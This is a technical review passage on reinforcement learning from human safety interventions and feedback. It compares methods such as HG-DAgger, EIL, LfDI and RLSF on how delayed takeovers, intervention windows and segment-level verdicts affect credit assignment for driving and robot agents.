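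Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, whereas a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that the road tests were too short for statistical significance, and that the method doesn't suit tasks in which the supervisor can't quickly spot and react to danger.

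In the vehicle example, the takeover at step 108 gives the training set demonstrations of how to leave the verge. It doesn't penalize the swerve at step 100 or show a better action for that step.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how imitating a supervisor's demonstrations can fail. An agent chooses left or right. Going right keeps it out of trouble, while going left leads to a state where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates the way out. A policy that always goes left and then copies the demonstration perfectly has zero imitation error, and so does a policy that goes right. Nothing in the training objective favours the policy that avoids trouble, so the agent can learn the one that needs a rescue in every episode.

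Late takeovers make this worse, because the demonstrations start from more dangerous states. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a supervisor who intervenes just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to dodge trees but not to stay on its path. They measured the effect on Humanoid, a simulated walking body, using a simulated expert as the supervisor because the body is too complex for a person to control. With datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with low delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with high delays. Episodes ended in failure about three times as often with high delays as with low ones.

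Delay can also distort HG-DAgger's warning signal. The method trains several networks, records how much they disagree at each takeover, and averages the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. If disagreement grows as the vehicle strays, late takeovers will set the threshold too high. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas look safe.

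Copying corrections can also make the agent slow. *Q-OIL* estimates that the average corrective action led to a route about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations that people gave from the start. *Q-OIL* therefore relies mainly on a bonus reward for the supervisor's actions and gives little weight to copying them. This creates a new credit problem, because reinforcement learning passes value backward through the steps. The bonus would reach the actions that led to the takeover and teach the agent to repeat them.

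To prevent this, *Q-OIL* keeps two value estimates. The task estimate $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns from the task reward $r$ alone. The estimate that guides the policy has the target

$$r+b\,\mathbf 1[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $b$ is the bonus, $\mathbf 1[\text{takeover}]$ is 1 when the supervisor is in control and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Future value comes only from the task estimate, so the bonus stays on the supervisor's own steps. In tests with a simulated supervisor, success held steady as $b$ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate got worse. This protects the swerve at step 100 from undeserved praise, but it still doesn't blame the swerve for the takeover.

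### Labelling the steps before a takeover

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, also uses the time when the supervisor did nothing. It sorts steps into three groups. The agent's last few steps before a takeover count as bad, its earlier steps count as good enough, and the supervisor's steps serve as examples to copy. A learned score $q(s,a)$, higher for worse actions, has to satisfy

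$$q(s,a)\le B\ \text{ for good steps},\qquad q(s,a)>B\ \text{ for bad steps}$$

where $B$ is a fixed threshold. In states where the supervisor acted, the supervisor's action must also score lower than every alternative. The learner penalises each violation in proportion to its size, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Since the good and bad labels need only the time of the takeover, they can also be applied to a stop that comes without a demonstration.

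Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to make a sharp right turn under a human supervisor. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car's planner looked that many steps ahead, and the car usually reached a bad state after planning toward it for about that long. The number wasn't based on the supervisor's reaction time.

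EIL needed 311 steps of human control before the car reliably avoided collisions, and HG-DAgger needed only 223. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, with a jerkiness of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. On the real car, EIL's extra labels produced smoother driving but didn't prevent collisions any sooner. EIL did learn faster in simulation, where a programmed expert intervened by a consistent rule. When Spencer and colleagues made that expert too tolerant, the agent received too little correction to learn well. In another simulated driving task, an expert that scored similar-looking states inconsistently limited how well the agent could perform.

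A longer delay corrupts both labels. With a window of five steps, EIL labels steps 103 to 107 bad, even though the vehicle is correctly braking throughout. It labels the swerve at step 100 "good enough" because the swerve falls outside the window. A window of 15 steps includes the swerve, but it also labels nine steps of ordinary driving and the same five steps of braking as bad.

Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. It performed poorly when they marked all 30 steps as bad, and also when they marked everything outside the bad window as good. They settled on marking only the steps outside the 30-step window as good, but this version still failed in every test episode of their Highway task.

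### Comparing windows instead of labelling steps

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), drops the assumption that every step in a window has the same quality. It assumes that the supervisor has an internal cost $c^*(s,a)$ and takes over once the total over a recent window exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ is lower for an attentive supervisor than for a distracted one. One severe error can exceed it, and so can many small errors together. In the model, with $w=30$, a takeover at step 35 depends only on errors from step 5 onward.

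This rule fits the finding about stalled progress better than it may seem to. Let $d(s)$ be the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to the goal, and let the cost of an action be the time it wastes, $1+d(s_{i+1})-d(s_i)$. Over $k$ actions the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is

$$k-\big[d(s_{t-k})-d(s_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the progress made, so the accumulated cost exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when progress falls below $k-\alpha$. The two accounts differ for hazards that waste no time. For example, a car speeding toward a junction makes good progress but may still alarm its supervisor.

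The learner lacks the value of $\alpha$, so after a takeover the supervisor rates how late it was on a four-level scale. People are poor at estimating exact delays but usually know afterwards whether they left little time to spare.

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a small deviation or slight slowdown |
| 2 | A significant mistake: a crash within 10 steps without help, a large slowdown, or a clear missed opportunity |
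| 3 | A critical state, in which only immediate action prevents failure |
| 4 | The agent has crashed, or the supervisor took control too late to prevent failure |

The supervisor can give these ratings after data collection ends. Episodes that ran without supervision and ended in failure automatically get a 4. The scale measures how far the situation had developed, not how many seconds had passed, so a prompt response to a sudden hazard can also get a 3. This does little harm, because the window before the response did contain a serious error.

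The ratings tell the learner which windows it can compare. Let window A end in a takeover at tolerance $\alpha_A$, and let window B pass without one at tolerance $\alpha_B$. If $\alpha_A\ge\alpha_B$, the total costs $C^*(A)$ and $C^*(B)$ must satisfy

$$C^*(A)>\alpha_A\ge\alpha_B\ge C^*(B)$$

so A was worse than B. If $\alpha_A$ is lower than $\alpha_B$, nothing follows, because the less attentive supervisor may have let something worse pass. The two windows can come from different episodes.

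A neural network learns a cost $c(s,a)$ from these comparisons. Writing $C$ for the sum of its predictions over a window, the model turns each pair into a probability:

$$P(A\text{ is worse})=\frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}}$$

Training minimises $-\ln P$. The comparison uses only the totals, so the learner could assign nearly all of A's cost to one step. But nothing in the comparison favours that, because each one pushes up the predicted cost of every step in A by the same amount. If swerving and braking always occur together, comparisons alone can't separate them.

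This is where the noisy-expert loss comes in. The learner takes an action $a^*$ that the supervisor performed, adds random noise $\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the size of the noise as the cost:

$$L_{\text{expert}}=\big(c(s,a^*+\epsilon)-\lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

The supervisor's own action then has a cost of about zero, and the cost of other actions rises with their distance from it. If the supervisor keeps braking after taking over at step 108, braking beside the verge gets a low cost. If demonstrations also show the supervisor driving straight along that stretch of road, ordinary driving gets a low cost too, which leaves the swerve as the only plausible source of the window's high cost. But if the supervisor releases the brake and steers back, the loss gives braking a higher cost, even though the difference in technique is harmless.

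Finally, the policy $\pi$ learns from both the cost and the corrections:

$$L_\pi=c(s,\pi(s))^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term applies in every recorded state, the second applies only where the supervisor acted, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. HG-DAgger has no equivalent of the first term. At step 100 there is no human action to copy, but if the cost network has learned to output a high value for swerving there, the first term moves the policy away from swerving.

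### How much the delay ratings help

People supervised the agent on three driving tasks in a two-dimensional traffic simulator. The termination rate is the share of episodes that ended because the agent collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The expert for Humanoid was again simulated, and that row gives the average reward (higher is better).

| Task | Supervisor | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
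|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, termination rate | Human | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout, termination rate | Human | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Intersection, termination rate | Human | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Humanoid, average reward | Simulated | 3,863 | 3,344 | 2,433 |

On Highway, LfDI's agent drove only slightly slower than HG-DAgger's and travelled almost twice as far before the episode ended, so timid driving doesn't explain its large gain. EIL's agent was the fastest and travelled the shortest distance, as one would expect if EIL had marked risky steps as good. Highway also provided more than 2,200 takeovers because the initial policy was poor there, compared with roughly 800 on Roundabout and 1,000 on Intersection.

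On Roundabout, LfDI completed the task in 72 percent of episodes and HG-DAgger in 61 percent. On Intersection, the completion rates were almost equal, and the difference in termination rates was only slightly larger than one standard deviation. Other cars in that simulation sometimes crash and block the junction, which limits how well any policy can do.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the method on Highway with parts removed or replaced. When they replaced the supervisor's hindsight ratings with the tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Accurate ratings therefore matter, although the method still beat HG-DAgger with the rough ones. Leaving out the unsupervised episodes raised the rate to 0.50. The rate was 0.99 without the noisy-expert loss and 0.84 with that loss but no comparisons, so neither was enough by itself.

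They also asked people to compare pairs of windows directly, using about as many comparisons as there had been takeovers. That gave a termination rate of 0.83. Takeovers with delay ratings were much more useful on this task, perhaps because each takeover window can be compared with many others without more human effort.

The Humanoid result is easier to interpret but less realistic. The simulated expert followed the accumulated-cost rule exactly, so the method's assumption about the supervisor was true by design, and its delay labels were precise. With 150 late takeovers, LfDI recovered about three fifths of the reward that HG-DAgger lost when delay went from low to high. Even under these favourable conditions, the simpler HG-DAgger with prompt takeovers did better than LfDI with late ones.

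### Rewriting the past or modelling the supervisor

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) describes a backtracking method that replaces the agent's mistakes before a takeover with estimates of what it should have done. The method stores the last $M$ steps. When the supervisor takes over, the method assumes that the action $M$ steps earlier was still right, and replaces the actions after it with a gradual transition from that action to the supervisor's first correction.

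Suppose $M$ is 15 and the supervisor steers away from the verge at 0.6 of full lock at step 108. With an even transition from straight driving at step 93, the label at step 100 changes from the swerve toward the verge to 0.28 away from it, which is a useful correction. But step 99 is labeled 0.24, although the vehicle was then in its lane and needed no steering. If $M$ is 5, the transition starts at step 103 and leaves out the swerve.

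Their second idea is to divide the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a compact description of the state the agent should reach $k$ steps later, and the lower level chooses the action to get there. A late takeover spoils the path, but the vehicle may be back where it belongs by the end of it. For the sub-goal to be useful, $k$ has to span both the delay and the recovery, but a large $k$ also makes the lower level's task harder. Bi and colleagues tested values from 1 to 15 and found that 5 worked best, which was 1.25 seconds at their four frames per second. In the example, 1.25 seconds after step 100 is only about half a second into the takeover, when the vehicle is probably still beside the verge.

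Both ideas increased the time and distance between takeovers in a driving simulator, and combining them worked best. The supervisor in the simulator was partly automatic, with a controller that followed a planned route and a person who took over from it when the car got stuck. Bi and colleagues also tested backtracking, without sub-goals, on a small radio-controlled truck among pedestrians. They reported that the need for takeovers fell, but didn't compare backtracking with another method on the truck.

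Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to explain why the supervisor acted at a particular moment. In their model, people compare the action $a_h$ they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and the probability of a takeover is

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-\kappa\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the supervisor's mental picture of the robot's policy, $\kappa$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The learner fits $\hat\pi$ and the robot's new policy together, so a step without a takeover is also evidence that the action the supervisor expected from the robot was not much worse than the supervisor's own.

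After four rounds of three episodes each with a human supervisor, a real robot arm trained with MILE fit a block through a tight hole in 80 percent of attempts. In a study with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds to predict them. Its simulated tests are weaker evidence, because the simulated humans intervened according to MILE's own model.

MILE evaluates each moment separately, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it doesn't capture a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. In the vehicle example, it would explain the takeover at step 108 by the action the supervisor expected at that step, which is more braking. It doesn't necessarily treat the swerve at step 100 as acceptable, because a supervisor who expected the vehicle to go straight had no reason to intervene then. But if the vehicle swerves there often enough that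 the supervisor expects it, the model treats the lack of a takeover as evidence that swerving is acceptable.

### Choosing the window

The table shows what different windows contain when the takeover comes as step 108 begins.

| Window | Steps | Contains the swerve? | Braking steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 103 to 107 | No | 5 | 0 |
| 8 steps | 100 to 107 | Yes | 5 | 2 |
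| 15 steps | 93 to 107 | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| 30 steps | 78 to 107 | Yes | 5 | 24 |

If the window is too short to include the mistake, the learner penalizes the agent's response to the mistake instead. EIL also treats the mistake itself as acceptable, and more episodes with the same delay reinforce the error. LfDI has a similar weakness. If the mistake happened 40 steps before the takeover and $w$ is 30, the comparison still requires a high total cost, so the learner has to assign that cost to steps that didn't cause the problem.

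A window that is too long wastes data and encourages excessive caution. EIL marks ordinary driving as bad if it falls in the window before a takeover. Many good labels for the same driving elsewhere can outweigh the bad ones, but if the approach to a hazard looks distinctive, the agent may learn to avoid it. LfDI handles long windows better because it doesn't require every step in the window to be bad. However, a longer window still contains more steps that could be the mistake, and it may contain two unrelated mistakes.

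A practical way to set the window's length is to replay a sample of takeovers, mark where each mistake began, and choose a length that covers nearly all of the gaps between mistake and takeover. A window as long as the average gap would miss the mistake in many of the slower cases. The sample should include takeovers from late in training, when supervisors are more trusting. If the gaps vary widely, the length could depend on each takeover's hindsight rating, with a short window at level 1 and a longer one at levels 3 and 4, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

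*Q-OIL*'s search for the $k$ that best predicts takeovers is an easier starting point, because it needs only a reasonable estimate of progress and nobody has to mark the mistakes. But the $k$ it finds may be too short for assigning blame. The vehicle is visibly in trouble in the last second before a takeover, so that second can predict the takeover very well even when the mistake happened several seconds earlier.

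## Choosing how often to ask for a verdict

Supervisors decide when to rate, take over or stop an agent, but when evaluators judge recorded behaviour, the developer decides how often to ask for a verdict, from once per episode to once per step. Suppose an agent has driven 1,000 one-minute episodes of 600 steps each. The evaluator would give 1,000 verdicts at one per episode, 10,000 at one per six-second segment, and 600,000 at one per step. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured, the step verdicts would take 133 hours. Watching every recording at normal speed takes about 17 hours, whether the evaluator gives one verdict at the end of each or ten along the way. A few segment verdicts per episode may therefore take little more time than one episode verdict. How much they help depends on whether they are yes-or-no answers or numbers, and on how large their errors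 are.

### Why long episodes waste yes-or-no answers

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. Each step has a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, where an unsafe step would have a negative reward. A segment whose rewards add up to $x$ gets a "good" verdict with probability

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

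They measure learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ episodes:

$$\mathcal R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

Here $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected total reward of the policy used in episode $k$, and $V^*$ is that of the best policy.

The SegBiTS algorithm finds the step rewards that best fit the verdicts so far, adds random noise to them so that the agent keeps trying alternatives, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. The upper bound on its regret contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, which grows exponentially with the episode length $H$ divided by the number of segments $m$.

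The factor comes from the shape of $\mu$, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. If $Hr_{\max}=20$, a policy that always earns the maximum of 20 gets a bad verdict about once in 490 million episodes, and a policy that earns 18 gets one about once in 66 million. Telling the two policies apart would take an unrealistic number of verdicts. If the evaluator judges ten equal segments instead, each segment's total is 2 or 1.8, and the chance of a bad verdict is 11.9 or 14.2 percent. A few thousand verdicts are enough to detect that difference.

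Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor in the hardest cases. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, and once $K$ is large enough, the regret is at least a constant times

$$\exp\!\Big(\big(\tfrac12-c_0\big)\tfrac{Hr_{\max}}{m}\Big)\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,m\,K}$$

where $c_0$ can be any small positive number. This expression also contains $\sqrt m$, which grows with the number of segments. In the hard case, the worse policy loses a little reward at every step, so a shorter segment shows a smaller difference while each verdict stays noisy. The upper bound has other terms that depend on $m$ too, so the exponential factor alone doesn't determine the best number of segments.

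The lower bound allows a rough comparison of budgets. If $c_0$ is negligible, the number of episodes needed to reduce the average shortfall to a given level is proportional to $m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/m}$. The number of verdicts is $m$ times the number of episodes. The table uses $Hr_{\max}=20$ and the 600-step episode.

| Segments | Steps in each | $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ | Episodes (relative) | Verdicts (relative) |
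|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 22,026 | 485 million | 485 million |
| 5 | 120 | 7.4 | 273 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.7 | 74 | 739 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.6 | 54 | 1,087 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.1 | 122 | 12,214 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.02 | 620 | 372,202 |

These are worst-case ratios and don't predict how many episodes a real project will need, but they do show that the first few divisions bring nearly all of the benefit. The number of episodes needed is lowest at 20 segments, and the number of verdicts is lowest at 10. Beyond that, more segments hurt only when the difference between policies is spread thinly over the episode. A single very dangerous action stands out as clearly in a short segment as in a long one.

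In simulations with nine states, five actions and 100-step episodes, regret after 30,000 episodes rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. The simulated evaluator followed $\mu$ exactly, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people judge this way.

A developer who can't ask for verdicts more often could ask a different question. If nearly every episode passes as safe, the evaluator could instead say whether the vehicle stayed at least half a metre from the verge throughout. Du and colleagues don't analyse this option, but the curve implies that a verdict is most useful when either answer is plausible.

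One verdict per episode can still be enough in principle. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) proves that regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall goes to zero. But the bound contains a factor of up to $e^{B/2}$, where $B$ limits the size of an episode's total, because of the same flat curve.

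Their agent also has a different goal, which is to maximise the chance of a good verdict. The best way to do this can depend on what has already happened in the episode. After a serious violation, the verdict will almost certainly be bad whatever happens next, so the agent has little reason to drive carefully for the remaining steps. An agent trained to earn as many good segment verdicts as possible has reason to drive carefully again when the next segment begins.

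### Numerical scores and the size of their errors

Du and colleagues also study evaluators who score each segment by its total reward plus noise. The number of segments, $m$, hardly matters in this setting. Their algorithm's regret grows as $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\sqrt{HK}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HK}$ in the hardest cases.

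The analysis assumes that noise arises independently at each step, so adding up ten segment scores gives the same total, with the same noise, as a single score for the episode. The ten scores give more information about where the reward came from, but the agent needs only good estimates of whole-episode totals to choose between policies. The gap between the two bounds means that segment scores could still help somewhat when there are many states and actions. In experiments with three states and five actions, regret stayed almost level as the number of segments grew, falling slightly when there were many.

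*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its learner works only from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with one score. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the score is correct on average. If the recorded episodes cover the relevant actions reasonably well, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ of them to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. By this comparison, having only one score per episode multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H$, which is 600 for the vehicle, ignoring constants.

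The proof uses a chain of $H$ states that the agent always visits in the same order. Each state offers two actions, one slightly better than the other, so neither exploration nor unpredictable transitions add to the difficulty. The score is extremely noisy because it is always either 0 or $H$, with the probability of $H$ equal to the true total divided by $H$. With 600 steps and a true total near 300, its standard deviation is about 300. Under Du and colleagues' assumptions, the sum of 600 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of only about 24.5.

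Neither paper makes this comparison, but the noise is enough to explain the disagreement. The variance in the chain is $H^2/4$, compared with $H$ for independent step errors, so each score carries less information by a factor proportional to $H$. With independent step errors in the chain, the same argument would require only about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The upper bound of Du and colleagues is of the same order for a chain with $H$ states and two actions.

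How often to ask a human evaluator for a verdict depends on how their errors grow with the length of the episode. Someone who tallies faults as they occur may make small independent errors. Someone who gives a mark out of ten at the end may be wrong by a fixed share of the scale, however long the episode. In that case, splitting an episode into ten separately scored parts cuts the variance of the total score tenfold, so the learner needs about a tenth as many episodes but the same number of scores.

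A small trial can show which case applies. Evaluators score each recording twice, using total points, with some recordings four times as long as the others. If the two scores differ twice as much for the long recordings as for the short ones, the errors behave like independent step errors and more segments will help little. If they differ four times as much, more segments are worthwhile.

Evaluators can also say which of two episodes was better. Ren and Xie show that the learner then needs about as many episodes as with scores, up to constants that depend on how people choose and can be huge. In their model, the probability of preferring an episode follows the same S-shaped curve, applied to the difference in total reward times a sensitivity $\gamma$, and the guarantee worsens roughly as $e^{\gamma H/2}$. Comparing a very good episode with a very bad one gives the learner little information,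 so it makes sense to pair episodes of similar quality.

### Verdicts that fail if any step is unsafe

Safety verdicts often don't add anything up. Under the rule of Chirra and colleagues, one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe. Ren and Xie analyse the equivalent goal for a whole episode, in which the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. They prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ recorded episodes. After $n$ episodes, its expected shortfall in the worst case is at least

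$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

where the best policy scores 1. At ten steps a second, a four-second episode has 40 steps, and the shortfall would still be at least 1/8 after about 275 billion episodes.

In the hard case, each of the $H$ steps offers a right and a wrong action, and the policy that collected the data picked between them with equal probability. Only one of the $2^H$ possible sequences passes, even though the data look well balanced because each right action appears in about half the episodes. Until the agent tries the passing sequence, every verdict is "unsafe" and rules out only the sequence it just tried.

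A mostly safe policy can avoid this problem. If it makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, a stretch of $L$ steps passes with probability $(1-p)^L$.

| Mistakes per step | 600-step episodes that pass | 60-step segments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | 37% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.24% | 55% |
| 1 in 20 | practically none | 4.6% |
| 1 in 2 (the coin flip) | none | practically none |

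The proof supports this reading, because the number of episodes in it grows with the inverse of the chance that the data contain the right sequence. That inverse is $2^H$ for coin flips and about 2.7 for a policy that makes one mistake per 600 steps. But Ren and Xie don't prove a general guarantee for mostly safe data, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are random. A vehicle that swerves at the same place in every episode never gets a safe episode verdict, even if its other 599 actions are perfect. With segment verdicts, only the segment containing the swerve is marked unsafe.

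If each step independently has a small probability $p$ of containing a mistake, and a segment passes only if it has none, a verdict gives the most information when half the segments pass. This happens at a length of about $0.69/p$ steps, or 69 steps for an agent that averages one mistake per 100. The best length grows as the agent improves, so a developer can start with short segments and lengthen them during training. When violations become very rare, the main constraint is the number of unsafe examples.

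Segments can also be too short for the supervisor to judge well. With six-step segments, the vehicle's swerve at step 100 falls in the segment covering steps 97 to 102, and the next segment, steps 103 to 108, contains only the braking. A supervisor who judges by visible danger may pass the first and fail the second. A 60-step segment covering steps 61 to 120 contains both events. Segments should therefore be longer than the usual gap between a mistake and its visible effect, and it is safer to end them at natural breaks, such as the end of a junction, than at fixed times. Du and colleagues analyse only equal segments and do not settle where boundaries are best placed.

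Replacing verdicts with scores doesn't necessarily reveal a violation. Ren and Xie consider a score that stops accumulating at the first failure. An agent that earns 1, 1 and then −1 for a catastrophe finishes with a total of 1, and so does an agent that earns 0.1 at each of ten steps. The distance reward of Kendall and colleagues has a similar ambiguity, since a car that drives fast until the safety driver takes over can score the same as one that drives slowly and safely. Recording separately how each episode ended removes this ambiguity.

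### A hard problem with only two steps

Shortening the segments doesn't always make credit easy to assign. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step problems in which the learner already knows how every action changes the state, but not the reward, which depends on $d$ parameters. If the learner sees the reward at each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. If it sees only the sum of the two rewards, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with $d$, even to get within 0.1.

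The cause is the form of the reward function. Even if a learner can work out rewards efficiently when it sees them one step at a time, the structure that makes this possible may be lost when it sees only their sum. A developer who models cost with a flexible function of many features therefore can't assume that feedback on two-step segments will be informative enough.

Chen and colleagues also show that when a single well-chosen distribution of data could cover the situations that all the candidate policies reach, learning from outcomes needs only about $H$ times as much data as learning from step rewards. They scale every episode's total reward to at most 1, so their powers of $H$ aren't directly comparable with those of Ren and Xie.

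Their algorithm gets this result partly by varying the episodes. In each round it runs $H$ episodes. The first follows the current policy for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy, the second switches after two steps, and so on. This changes which actions occur together, which helps separate their effects. The algorithm also fits the rewards and the long-run values jointly. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck collecting no useful data, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. A developer who trains a cost model on an initial batch of verdicts and never revisits it runs a similar risk.

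### Searching a recording for the first violation

The evaluator doesn't have to examine every episode equally closely. If a run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, as in Low and colleagues' example, the evaluator could save effort by judging it at step 30, then repeating the process on the half of the interval where the verdict changed.

Binary search for the first unsafe step works if a violation can't be undone, so that once a run becomes unsafe, every longer prefix (the run from the start up to some later step) is unsafe too. The answers then change from "safe" to "unsafe" exactly once, and each question halves the number of places where the change could be. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^9=512$ possibilities and ten can distinguish $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so ten questions are enough for 600 steps.

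Suppose the vehicle's wheel first crosses the edge of the road at step 107. The questions and answers could go like this:

| Question | Safe up to step | Answer | First violation lies in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | No | 1 to 300 |
| 2 | 150 | No | 1 to 150 |
| 3 | 75 | Yes | 76 to 150 |
| 4 | 112 | No | 76 to 112 |
| 5 | 93 | Yes | 94 to 112 |
| 6 | 102 | Yes | 103 to 112 |
| 7 | 107 | No | 103 to 107 |
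| 8 | 104 | Yes | 105 to 107 |
| 9 | 105 | Yes | 106 to 107 |
| 10 | 106 | Yes | 107 |

If 50 of the 1,000 episodes are unsafe, asking for one verdict per episode and then searching each unsafe episode takes 1,500 answers. Asking for ten verdicts per episode, one for each segment, would take 10,000 answers and narrow each violation down only to a six-second segment.

The saving depends on how the evaluator answers. Playing the recording from the start for each question in the table would take 125 seconds, about twice the length of the episode. Somebody who watches the episode once may notice the violation without any search. The search is worthwhile when a single snapshot can answer the question, as with a dented bumper or a deleted file, or when each judgement needs a slow test or an expensive expert. Snapshots don't work for a car that leaves its lane and returns, because the later ones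 look safe.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem here than in ordinary labelling, because one error sends the search into the wrong part of the recording. If each answer is correct 90 percent of the time, all ten are correct in only 35 percent of searches. Taking the majority answer of three evaluators at each step raises this to 75 percent if their errors are independent. Checking the steps on either side of the result catches many of the remaining errors. The search finds only the first violation, so it can miss a later, more serious one.

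Even a perfect search finds the first visible violation, which may not be the cause. Here it finds step 107, when the vehicle is already braking, so that step is best used as the end of an intervention window.

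## Dividing an episode's verdict among its steps

An evaluator can search a recording for a violation only if they can go back to it. Often the only feedback is a verdict on each episode, and the learner has to compare episodes to work out which steps led to the verdicts. Steps that also occur in accepted episodes are probably harmless, so the learner assigns more blame to steps that occur mostly in rejected ones. In the worst case this takes exponentially many episodes, but it can work well when the agent is mostly safe and its episodes vary.

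### What the comparison can separate

Suppose the evaluator rejects any episode that contains an unsafe step, and the only unsafe step is a swerve toward the verge. The table shows three possible sets of 100 episodes, each with 80 accepted and 20 rejected.

| | Braking without a swerve is common | Braking without a swerve is rare | Braking never occurs without a swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: ordinary driving only | 50 | 70 | 80 |
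| Accepted: ordinary driving and braking | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejected: ordinary driving, a swerve and braking | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share accepted among episodes with ordinary driving | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share accepted among episodes with braking | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| Share accepted among episodes with a swerve | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A simple learner might blame any action whose episodes the evaluator mostly rejected. If braking often occurs without a swerve, the learner correctly blames only the swerve. But if the two actions always occur together, their records are identical and the learner blames both.

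In the middle column, ten accepted episodes contain braking. An accepted episode contains no unsafe step, so braking must be safe, but the majority rule still assigns blame to it. The same rule would assign blame to ordinary driving if the evaluator rejected more than half of all episodes.

### RLSF: each step inherits the verdict

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the method of Chirra and colleagues, uses this majority rule. The evaluator watches an episode and then labels its segments, which can be as long as the whole episode. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is $\prod_t p_t$, and the obvious way to learn from an unsafe label is to maximise

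$$\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big)$$

For long segments the product collapses toward zero. Even if every one of 600 steps has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the product is only 0.0024, and training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore uses a surrogate objective, which replaces $1-\prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$. The logarithm then becomes a sum:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t\log p_t-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t\log(1-p_t)$$

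In effect, each step inherits its segment's label, as if every step in an unsafe segment were unsafe. What remains is an ordinary classification problem with some wrong labels. If an action occurs $n_g$ times in safe segments and $n_b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

$$p^*=\frac{n_g}{n_g+n_b}$$

RLSF gives the action a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise.

This simplification discards information. In the middle column of the table, the original objective has a perfect solution in which only the swerve is unsafe, but RLSF treats braking as unsafe too. It errs only by treating safe steps as unsafe, because an unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost, if the labels are consistent and the data cover every state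 and action. However, the agent may be needlessly cautious and earn less reward.

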